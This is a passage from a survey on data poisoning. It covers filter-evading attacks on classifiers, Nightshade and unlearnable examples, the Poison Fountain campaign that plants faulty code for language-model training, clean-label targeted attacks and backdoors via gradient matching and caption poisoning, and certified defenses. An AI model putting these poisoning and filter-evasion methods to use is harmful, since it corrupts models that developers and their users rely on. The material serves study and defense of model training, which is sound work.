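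Steinhardt and colleagues find the lowest limit by repeatedly picking the point in $F$ with the highest loss and adjusting $\theta$ to reduce that loss. The points they collect also form an attack, and if its damage comes close to the limit, the limit is not far above the worst damage possible. The method assumes that the model performs similarly on training and test data, and that the filters don't remove important clean examples. It also requires a convex loss (one with no separate valleys where training could get stuck), so the guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

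Poisoning raised the error rate much more on text than on images. In two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack the researchers tried raised the error rate above 4%, even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The calculated upper limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews from the website IMDB, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The images of 1s and 7s have 784 features and form well-separated classes. The reviews have 89,527 features, one per distinct word, and the centroids of positive and negative reviews lie close together. Most of the words are irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, which gives the attacker many ways to build harmful examples that still pass the filters.

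These figures are for an "oracle" filter that knows the true centroids. A real defender usually has to estimate them from data that already contains the poison. With 5% poison or less, the image tasks remained safe. At 30%, the poison shifted the centroids and tilted the slab, so points far outside the original limits could pass. The error rate rose from about 1% on each task to 40% on the digits and 22% on dogs and fish. A defender with some trusted data can avoid this problem by fitting the filter to that data alone, as *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes.

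### Attacks designed to pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that a defender could fit to poisoned data. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three discarded examples that were far from their nearest neighbours, that a trained model fitted badly, or that didn't follow the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker added at most three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, so every filter could in principle have removed all the poison.

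The table gives the highest error rate that any of their attacks reached against whichever filter worked best:

| Task | Clean training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| All ten digits | 60,000 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

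The filters failed for two main reasons. Some judge an example by its neighbours, and an attacker can supply those neighbours by placing many poisoned points close together. Others look for examples that the model fits badly, but a tight cluster pulls the model towards fitting it, which lowers the cluster's loss and helps it pass. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM and a fixed filter of a common type, if some set of poisoned points can produce a certain model, then copies of just two points, one per class, can produce it too. Removing duplicates helps little, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

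The sphere and slab filters are harder to evade with clusters of poisoned points because a small amount of poison barely moves a centroid. But this also makes the filters' limits predictable, so an attacker can search within them for the most harmful points. One attack does this with the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues, moving any point that leaves the permitted region back to the nearest place inside it.

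Their fastest attack avoids most of the two-level problem. The attacker first chooses a bad model $\theta'$, for example by training on the clean data plus mislabelled test examples. The attacker then looks for poison that would make the victim's training arrive at that model. Leaving out the term that keeps the weights small, this happens when the pulls of the clean and poisoned examples on the model cancel out:

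$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\nabla\ell(\theta';x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla\ell(\theta';x,y)=0$$

On the Enron data, this attack took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%, while the gradient method took 286 minutes. Knowing the bad model in advance also lets the attacker choose poison that this model fits well, which is a problem for any defence that treats a large error as a sign of poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) rejects the sphere and slab filters and describes Trim, a method for models that predict numbers, as the best existing defence. Trim repeatedly refits the model to the examples with the smallest errors, so poison designed to fit well might survive it too.

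Koh and colleagues gave the attacker several advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the victim's training method. When the victim used a different loss function or a less exact training procedure, the filter for badly fitted examples greatly reduced the damage, but the other filters did not. The researchers also assumed that no person would inspect the data. Each poisoned email was only a list of word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a person could well find it odd.

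### Noticing the damage and finding the cause

A developer with trusted test data would notice most of these attacks. The Enron test set has 1,035 emails, and an SVM trained on clean data misclassifies about 30 of them. After the strongest attack, it misclassifies about 245. Chance variation accounts for a difference of only about five emails either way.

Finding the responsible emails is much harder. The attack added about 124 of them to 4,137 clean ones, and the filters removed more than 200 emails without preventing the damage. When there is only one poisoned example, as in Biggio and colleagues' digit experiment, a developer can find it by retraining without each of the 101 images in turn. This doesn't work against 124 poisoned emails clustered in a few places, because the others still cause the same damage when one is removed. Reject On Negative Impact, the SpamBayes defence, reduces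 this problem by testing each message with a small sample of mail, but Koh and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. A developer who can't find the poisoned emails can still return to an earlier model or discard everything that arrived after the accuracy fell.

Test data from the same poisoned source hide some of the damage, but only up to a limit, because each wrong test label can conceal at most one mistake:

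$$\text{measured error}\ \geq\ \text{true error}-\text{share of wrong test labels}$$

An attack that does damage far out of proportion to its poison rate therefore still shows up in the measured error, even if the test data is poisoned at the same rate. If 20% of the labels are wrong in both the training and test data, and the true error is 50%, the developer will still measure at least 30%. In the Enron case, poisoning the test set at the same 3% rate would lower the measured error only from 23.7% to about 23%.

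An attack that raises the error rate by no more than the fraction of labels it flips can go entirely unmeasured if the test set contains the same false labels. Suppose an attacker flips every label on one kind of input that makes up 10% of the data, and the model learns the false labels perfectly. The model now gets that 10% wrong, but those answers are scored as correct because they match the false labels in the test set. One of Xiao and colleagues' methods looks for such flips, which the original classifier fits badly but the retrained one fits well.

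A developer with no earlier model for comparison may not suspect poisoning even when the error is visible. Even an SVM trained on clean data gets 12% of film reviews wrong, so someone whose first model gets 29% wrong may conclude that reviews are hard to classify.

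## Data owners who poison image generators: Nightshade

Artists who publish their work online can ask AI companies not to train on it, but companies comply voluntarily and artists can't reliably check whether they do. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposed a tool to deter companies from ignoring these requests. It alters pictures almost invisibly, so that an image generator trained on enough of them draws the wrong things. The poisoner here owns the data, and the victim is a developer who takes it without permission.

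A text-to-image generator learns to turn a written prompt into a picture by training on captioned pictures, usually hundreds of millions from the web. During training, the developer adds noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. Afterwards, the model can start from pure noise and produce a new picture that matches a prompt. Most of these models work on a compressed form of the picture, a list of numbers called its features, which a network called an encoder computes.

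### Few pictures for each word

An attacker who wants to corrupt a single concept competes only with the training pictures related to it, even if the full training set has hundreds of millions. Shan and colleagues counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million image-caption pairs. "Dog" appeared in 0.1% of captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of captions, or fewer than 240,000. Even when they included captions with related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf" for "dog", more than 92% of the nouns were still below 0.2%.

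The researchers first tried a crude attack that paired captions about one concept with pictures of another, such as captions about dogs with pictures of cats. They tested it on 121 concepts and four models. They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs, and further trained three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 new pairs. With 1,000 mislabelled pictures, more than 90% of the images the models generated for the poisoned concept were wrong. However, a filter that compares captions with pictures caught 89% of the poison.

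Nightshade needs fewer pictures and hides them better. Ordinary pictures of dogs differ in so many ways that their effects on the model partly cancel out. The attacker makes the poison more consistent by choosing captions that centre on the word "dog" and asking an image generator for "a photo of a cat" to get typical cats. The cats themselves never go online. Instead, the attacker takes a real photograph of a dog, $x$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that brings its features close to those of a generated cat, $x^a$:

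$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\big\|^2+\alpha\max\big(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\,0\big)$$

$F$ is the encoder, and LPIPS estimates how visible a change is to people. The second term penalises changes more visible than a set limit $p$, and $\alpha$ weights the penalty. The calculation took about 94 seconds per picture. This is a clean-label attack because a person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, while the model receives features close to those of a cat.

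When Shan and colleagues added 100 Nightshade pictures to the training data of Stable Diffusion XL, 85% of the images it generated for the poisoned concept were wrong, according to an automatic classifier. The figure was 96% with 200 pictures and under 8% for unpoisoned models. The attacker doesn't have to know which model the developer uses, because 200 pictures made with one model still had a success rate of 72% to 90% against the others.

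The figure of 100 pictures depends on the size of the update. The existing models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures, but an update of 100,000 similar pairs would contain only about 160 pictures related to it. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of it. If that ratio held for a model trained from scratch on 600 million pairs, an attacker would need roughly 20,000 poisoned pictures for an average concept. Updating an existing model is common, though, and the damage lasts. Stable Diffusion 2, poisoned with 500 pictures, still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean pairs.

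### From one word to the whole model

A user can't easily avoid the poison by rewording the prompt. Poisoning "dog" also damaged "puppy" and "husky". Shan and colleagues measured how far the effect spread in Stable Diffusion XL, using the distance between concepts in the model's encoding of text:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range (average) | Wrong images after 100 poisoned pictures | After 300 |
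|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The last row is within the error rate of an unpoisoned model, so one attack leaves most of the vocabulary intact. There are exceptions. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled prompts naming the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, although the two phrases are far apart in the encoding. The attack is therefore broader than a targeted attack on a few chosen inputs, and closer to the attacks on subgroups that Jagielski and colleagues studied.

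Many owners might each poison a different concept. To simulate this, Shan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen concepts with 100 pictures each and measured the model's general image quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Stable Diffusion XL scored 15.0 before poisoning, 28.5 with 100 poisoned concepts, 39.6 with 250 and 47.4 with 500, close to the 49.4 that random noise scores. With 250 concepts poisoned, even prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" and "seashell", gave visibly worse pictures. The researchers suspect that the mismatched data damages the coarse features that all pictures share and the model's ability to connect text with images, but they left the cause to future work.

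Together, the narrow attacks had become an availability attack. It took 25,000 poisoned pictures, 100 for each of 250 concepts, which made up 20% of the update. That is about the share Shan and colleagues cite as typical for indiscriminate attacks on classifiers. The model trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned concepts for similar damage. At 100 pictures each, that would be just under 5% of its training data. This kind of attack is plausible because the owners don't have to coordinate, and each one needs only enough pictures for a single concept.

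Nightshade is meant to deter developers from training on unlicensed pictures, so they have to know about it, whereas most poisoners want to stay unnoticed. Shan and colleagues released it as an app for Windows and Mac and reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days. They hope the risk of having to return to an older model will persuade developers to license pictures.

### Pictures that teach a model nothing

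An owner may only want to make the data useless for training. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did this for image classifiers by adding faint noise that makes the training loss smaller. The owner trains a model on the data and repeatedly adjusts the noise on each image to help that model predict the label:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|\leq\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

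Here $\delta_i$ is the noise on image $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. The noise leaves the developer's model with few errors to learn from. The shortcut is easiest to see when every image in a class carries the same noise, because a model can then label all the birds correctly by recognising the bird noise, without learning what a bird looks like. Noise designed separately for each image has no such obvious link with the label, but Huang and colleagues argue that it also keeps the loss low, so the model still has little to learn from.

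On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the noise changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to between 16% and 20%, while random guessing would give 10%. A developer whose test images carried the same class noise could see high accuracy and not notice the problem.

The protection almost disappears if the developer has some clean images. With noise on 80% of the training set, the model's accuracy was about 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%. The shortcut doesn't work on clean images, so the model has to learn their real content to reduce its loss on them. The altered images contributed little, which may satisfy an owner who only wants to withhold data, but they didn't damage the model.

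Owners do better when they control every image of a subject. Huang and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 people in a set of more than 10,000. A face-recognition model then identified those people in clean photographs 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. A related system that judges whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the 50 people, because it had learned general facial features from the other people's photographs.

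Developers can also use adversarial training, which adds worst-case noise to images during training so that the model stops relying on faint patterns. Huang and colleagues found that this restored accuracy to 79%, even against slightly stronger noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes a version designed to survive adversarial training, but Yu and Sakuma found that it too had almost no effect when 20% of the data was clean.

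Yu and Sakuma designed their own method for mixtures of altered and clean images. Like the fastest attack by Koh and colleagues, it starts from a deliberately bad model, here one trained partly on false labels. The owner then adjusts the noise so that training on the mixture, with correct labels, moves the developer's model towards the bad one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94% to 60% when 80% of the images were altered, and to 72% when 40% were altered. With the best of the seven earlier methods they tested, accuracy was 86% and 92% respectively.

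This noise actively damages the model, but it is about three times as strong as Huang and colleagues' noise and therefore easier to see. When it was only as strong as theirs, accuracy stayed at 91% even with 80% of the images altered. Poisoned images must also make up at least 40% of the training data, a share few individual owners could supply. In Yu and Sakuma's tests, a developer who trained a separate model on each source of data identified the poisoned source every time, because the model trained on it did so badly.

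### Detecting and removing the changes

Shan and colleagues tested several filters against Nightshade, and none worked well. Removing pictures with unusually high loss caught 47% of the poison and wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures. Of 300 poisoned pictures, 159 remained, more than enough for the attack to work. Replacing every caption with an automatically written one didn't help much, because the captioning model also labeled the poisoned dog pictures "dog".

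A filter trained specifically on Nightshade did far better. Nightshade is public, so anyone can run it on their own pictures and collect examples of its changes. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used such examples to train a detector that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. If that detection rate held on the web, a developer would have to collect about 500,000 Nightshade pictures for 100 to get past the detector. LightShed can also estimate the change to a picture and remove it. The project gives its code only to researchers who request it, though others could presumably build something similar.

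A newer method requires no knowledge of the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". These models compress the picture and rebuild it using patterns learned from clean images, which tends to remove faint alterations. The method defeated six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes. In a user study on Mist, a tool that protects artists' styles, it outperformed LightShed. Nightshade was not among the six, but it is probably vulnerable because it also relies on faint changes.

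Shan and colleagues had answered part of this in advance, arguing that if a developer detects and discards Nightshade pictures, the tool has worked as a "do-not-train" filter, as the artist wanted. Yu and Sakuma say much the same about their own method. This answer holds only if the developer discards the pictures, because a developer who can remove the alteration can train on the artist's work as if it were unprotected. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used without consent.

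Protectors are also at a disadvantage because they can't update a picture that someone has already downloaded, while removal tools keep improving. Pleimling and colleagues tried to strengthen two protection schemes by designing the alterations to withstand their own denoiser, but the denoiser still removed them. They suggest hiding the changes in an image's broad, gradual variations instead of its fine detail. One watermark that does this looked promising, but they found that cropping 0.7% of the image destroyed it.

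### Poisoning as protest

In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed bad data to the programs that collect text for AI training. It gives them links to hide in their pages, which lead to an almost endless supply of code containing errors. The campaign says on its website that it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because it considers them a threat to the human species, Futurism reported. An insider told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. They think regulation can't stop a technology that is already so widespread. According to Red Hot Cyber, they also distrust regulation because the largest companies lobby against government interference.

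One sample of the poison appeared in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 started on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The sample is a program that calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite, but it gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 km instead of about 6,371 and subtracts the satellite's altitude instead of adding it. At the altitude listed in the sample, the program would stop with an error because it would try to take the arcsine of 1.08, which doesn't exist. A developer who ran the code before training on it would catch this mistake, but might not catch a subtler one.

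Several people in the discussion expected AI companies to filter out the poison, since they already spend heavily on checking their data. Others replied that a simple text search would not find the samples, because a language model generates them and makes each one different. This variety may also weaken the poison. Nightshade works with few pictures because they all push one concept in the same direction, whereas unrelated programming errors may largely cancel each other out.

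The campaign's critics also worry that it could harm people and organisations it isn't aimed at. One commenter asked what would happen if somebody followed a poisoned model's medical advice and died. In TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, Eric Hal Schwartz argues that poisoning is a greater danger in systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often rely on narrower data and fewer security checks. Supporters answered that relying on these models for such decisions is already unsafe, and that people should trust them less. One argued that making AI worse, even for a while, would give people time to take other action against it.

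Nightshade raises a milder version of the same problem. An artist who uses it alters only their own pictures, and a developer who doesn't train on them is unaffected. But a successful attack corrupts the model's images of the targeted concept for everyone who uses the model, including people who never took anyone's work.

There appears to be no public evidence that Nightshade or Poison Fountain has changed a model in public use. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on their own copies of widely used models, and Poison Fountain's supporters have not published any test of its effect. Outsiders would have difficulty confirming an effect, because they rarely know what data a company trained on, and badly drawn dogs or faulty code can have many other causes.

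## One chosen image misclassified: Poison Frogs

Nightshade spoils a model's pictures of a whole concept, whereas a targeted attack may cause a model to misclassify only one person's face or one suitcase in a luggage scanner. Targeted attacks suit attackers who can't alter the input they want misclassified. At a staffed security desk, for example, a guard would notice anyone wearing strange glasses to confuse the face-recognition system.

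In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed how a clean-label attack can make a neural network misclassify one chosen image. The attacker puts slightly altered pictures on the web and waits for a developer to collect them.

### Matching the target's features

A neural network processes an image in layers. The second-to-last layer produces the image's features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that uses them to choose a class.

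The attacker picks a target image $t$ and a base image $b$, which comes from the class the attacker wants the target to end up in. To get a certain fish classified as a dog, the attacker uses the fish as the target and any dog as the base. The poisoned image $p$ is the solution to this problem:

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$. The first term is small when the poison's features match the fish's. The second is small when its pixels match the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The attacker starts with the dog and alternates between two steps. One changes the pixels to bring the features closer to the fish's, and the other moves the pixels part of the way back towards the dog. The result is a feature collision: a picture that looks like a dog to a person but has almost the same features as the fish. (Nightshade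 applies the same idea to image generators.)

A person labels this picture "dog". To fit that label, retraining moves the boundary between the classes until the poison is on the dog side. The target has nearly the same features, so it tends to cross the boundary too. The target is not in the training set, so the training loss does not penalize the model for misclassifying it.

How close the features must be depends on the retrained classifier. Suppose the last layer computes a score $s(x)=w^\top f(x)+c$, which is positive for dogs and negative for fish. Then:

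$$s(t)\ \geq\ s(p)-\|w\|\,\|f(p)-f(t)\|$$

If retraining raises the poison's score above the last term, the target's score must be positive too. Shafahi and colleagues stopped adjusting a poison once the distance between its features and the target's fell below 3, a threshold based on the smallest distance between any two of their training images.

### Retraining only the last layer

Developers with little data often take a network somebody else has trained and retrain only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues did this with InceptionV3, a public image network, using 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They assumed an attacker who knew the network's parameters but not the training pictures, and ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned picture.

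The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Clean accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two test images, and by at most 0.4 points. The success rate was still 100% when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

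One poison picture among 1,801 training pictures rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. It had so much influence because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures, so it could fit every label exactly, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues caution that an attacker can't generally expect a 100% success rate.

### Retraining the whole network

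A feature collision depends on the features staying the same. If the developer retrains every layer, the features change, and the poison can stop resembling the target.

Shafahi and colleagues saw this happen when they took a small, already trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it further on data that included one poisoned frog with the features of an airplane. The early layers changed so that the frog's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's stayed where they were. The boundary hardly moved. The poison had exploited a flaw in the early layers, and training on the correctly labelled frog corrected that flaw.

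Poison Frogs made two additions to the attack to get around this. The first was to blend a faint copy of the target, at 20% or 30% opacity, into each base image before adjusting it. This watermark gave the poison and the target some visible content in common, which made them harder for the network to separate. The second was to use many poisons made from different base images, because the network would then have to learn features that distinguish the target from all of them. When the attack worked, the target's features shifted into the wrong class along with the poisons', while the boundary still hardly moved.

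With 50 poisons, the network classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time over 30 trials, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. In attacks that tried to get airplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The network's clean accuracy was 74.5% before poisoning, and Shafahi and colleagues don't report it after poisoning.

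### Matching gradients instead of features

A network trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker has no existing features to match. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained this way. Before then, some researchers had concluded that neural networks were more resistant to poisoning than other models. The *MetaPoison* attack simulates a few steps of the victim's training and adjusts the poison according to the result, which takes a lot of computing. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) reported that this method would have taken over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its own attack, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

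Training changes a network's parameters $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training loss $L$ fastest. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss on the target when it carries the false label the attacker wants. After one training step of size $\eta$, this loss changes by approximately:

$$-\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}},\,\nabla_\theta L\big\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, each step that fits the training data also moves the target towards the false label. An attacker who could put the mislabelled target into the training set would get this effect directly. Geiping and colleagues imitate it with correctly labelled images. To have an otter classified as a dog, they take $P$ pictures of dogs and look for small changes $\Delta_i$ that minimise the following quantity, where $F$ is the network:

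$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(t),y_{\text{adv}}\big),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i\big)\Big)$$

This value is 0 when the combined gradient of the poisoned dogs points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled otter, and 1 when they are at right angles. The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, so the attack does not need a fixed feature extractor.

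The attacker calculates the changes on one trained network, but the victim's network will pass through many other sets of parameters. Geiping and colleagues prove that the target's loss under the false label keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough. They can't guarantee the alignment, but in a test on CIFAR-10 it stayed positive on average throughout training with poisoned data, though not with clean data.

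Developers usually crop and flip training images at random, which can disrupt the changes an attacker has made to them. In one CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random crops and flips while designing the poison, the rate rose to 91%.

A standard network trained from scratch on ImageNet misclassified the target 80% of the time after the attacker altered 0.05% of the training images, changing no pixel value by more than 8. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with stronger changes, to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains models that customers can't inspect. The model ranked the false label first in one of five runs and in its top five in all of them.

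### Three captions among three million

These attacks rely on subtle changes because somebody might check the labels. Models such as CLIP learn from pictures on the web and their captions, which nobody checks. Carlini and Terzis (2021) found in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that an attacker can then succeed with a few false captions.

A model of this kind has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Training adjusts them so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, the user compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a basketball" and picks the closest match. The attacker publishes the target picture several times with different captions about the wrong class. A single false caption might not work, because training could fit it by changing the caption's representation instead of the picture's. When the captions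 vary, changing the picture's representation is simpler.

Carlini and Terzis tested this on two collections of captioned pictures. Three poisoned picture-caption pairs among 3 million made the model put the target in the attacker's chosen class, one of 1,000, in 40% of attempts. Fifteen pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Clean accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Planting a backdoor took more poisoned pairs. Poisoning about 300, or 0.01% of the smaller collection, succeeded 50% of the time.

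Attackers could plausibly get this much poison into a real dataset. *SAGE* (2026) cites research showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, by buying expired web domains that the list still pointed to. That share is about 40,000 pictures, 100 times the share Carlini and Terzis needed for a targeted attack. Their attack isn't clean-label, however, and a person checking the captions could easily spot the false ones.

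### Success rates under standard conditions

Researchers had tested most of these attacks under conditions they chose themselves. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated the original experiments and then changed one condition at a time. It studied feature collision and convex polytope, a related attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019). Convex polytope uses several poisons whose features surround the target's, making the target's features a weighted average of theirs. Any linear boundary that puts all the poisons on one side therefore puts the target there too.

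In the recreated experiments, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%. With common training practices such as random crops and flips, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Both attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim used a different type of network from the one the attacker used to make the poison. When the victim's model received a mirror image of the target, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time, which is a serious weakness for an attacker who can't predict the exact photograph.

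Some of the poison was not clean-label either, as one altered cat was distorted beyond recognition. Schwarzschild and colleagues also question comparing attacks by poison rate. When they kept the rate at 1% and varied the training set size, success rates changed with no consistent trend.

They therefore proposed a benchmark with random targets, normal training practices and a maximum change of 8 to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may poison 1% of the data, which is 25 images when the victim retrains the last layer and 500 when the victim trains from scratch. The table gives the success rates, including those of two newer attacks. Bullseye polytope is a variation on Zhu's method.

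| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

Gradient matching addresses part of the criticism, since it works on networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues also improved its success across different types of network. Poison made with one type succeeded only 8% of the time against a very different type, VGG11. When they made the poison with six networks of three types, including VGG11, the rate rose to 35%, and the average across the three types was 41%. But the attacker still had to include the victim's type of network. The benchmark also gives attackers the exact target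 image, so it doesn't test whether newer attacks would still work if the camera angle changed.

Success rates can also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The attacker knew the victim's type of network and its training data, and the average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the 900 attacks worked in every trial, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Pictures that a clean network classified correctly throughout its training were harder to attack, which fits the earlier result for airplanes classified with low confidence.

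Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets. That is the right test when an attacker needs to get one particular suitcase through, but an attacker with many suitcases can choose the easiest. Developers can measure how vulnerable different inputs are without running any attack and give the most vulnerable ones extra protection, provided they know in advance which inputs matter.

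### Guarantees for a single prediction

Clean accuracy gives almost no information about a targeted attack, since the test set probably doesn't contain the target. In the dog and fish experiment, the model classified two fewer test images correctly after the attack, which is no more than the chance variation between test sets of that size. Filters don't help much against gradient matching, because its poisoned images have features that are spread out like those of clean images. The limit that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated for support vector machines applies to the average loss, which can stay low even when one chosen image is misclassified.

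A developer can instead seek a guarantee for each prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training data into $k$ non-overlapping parts, training one model on each part and combining their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based only on that image, for instance on the sum of its pixel values, so an inserted poison can't move clean images to another part. The poison therefore affects only one model, and at most one vote.

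Suppose 150 models vote for "stop sign" and 60 for "speed limit". At worst, each inserted poison turns one vote for "stop sign" into one for "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 poisons the vote is still at least 106 to 104. After 45 it could be tied at 105. In general, if $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the prediction can't change after this many insertions or deletions:

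$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an image counts as two changes, because one model may lose the original while another gains the altered version. The vote of 150 to 60 is therefore safe against only 22 altered images.

The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker designs the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee doesn't mean that the original prediction was correct.

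The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. The last column of this table gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which the vote still provably gets at least half of the test images right:

| Data | Models | Clean accuracy | Insertions or deletions withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
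| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

An ordinary network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by roughly 25 points. The guarantee covers nine inserted images or four altered ones, while the benchmark lets an attacker alter 500. Adding models makes the results worse on CIFAR-10. With 50 models, each one trains on about 1,000 images and is right only 56% of the time, and with 1,000 models, each one trains on about 50.

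*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each image to train several models, assigned by a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models it trains learn from as few examples as possible. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need less data rather than from better voting.

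The method does much better when the attacker can change only labels, because the developer can then trust the images. Every model can learn features from the full set of images and use only its own part of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy and could withstand 392 flipped labels.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves on this kind of guarantee. The original method assumes that one flipped label is always enough to change a model's vote. The new method calculates how many flips each model can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would change the overall result. If every model in the vote of 150 to 60 needed at least three flips, an attacker would need at least 135 flips to force a tie, instead of 45.

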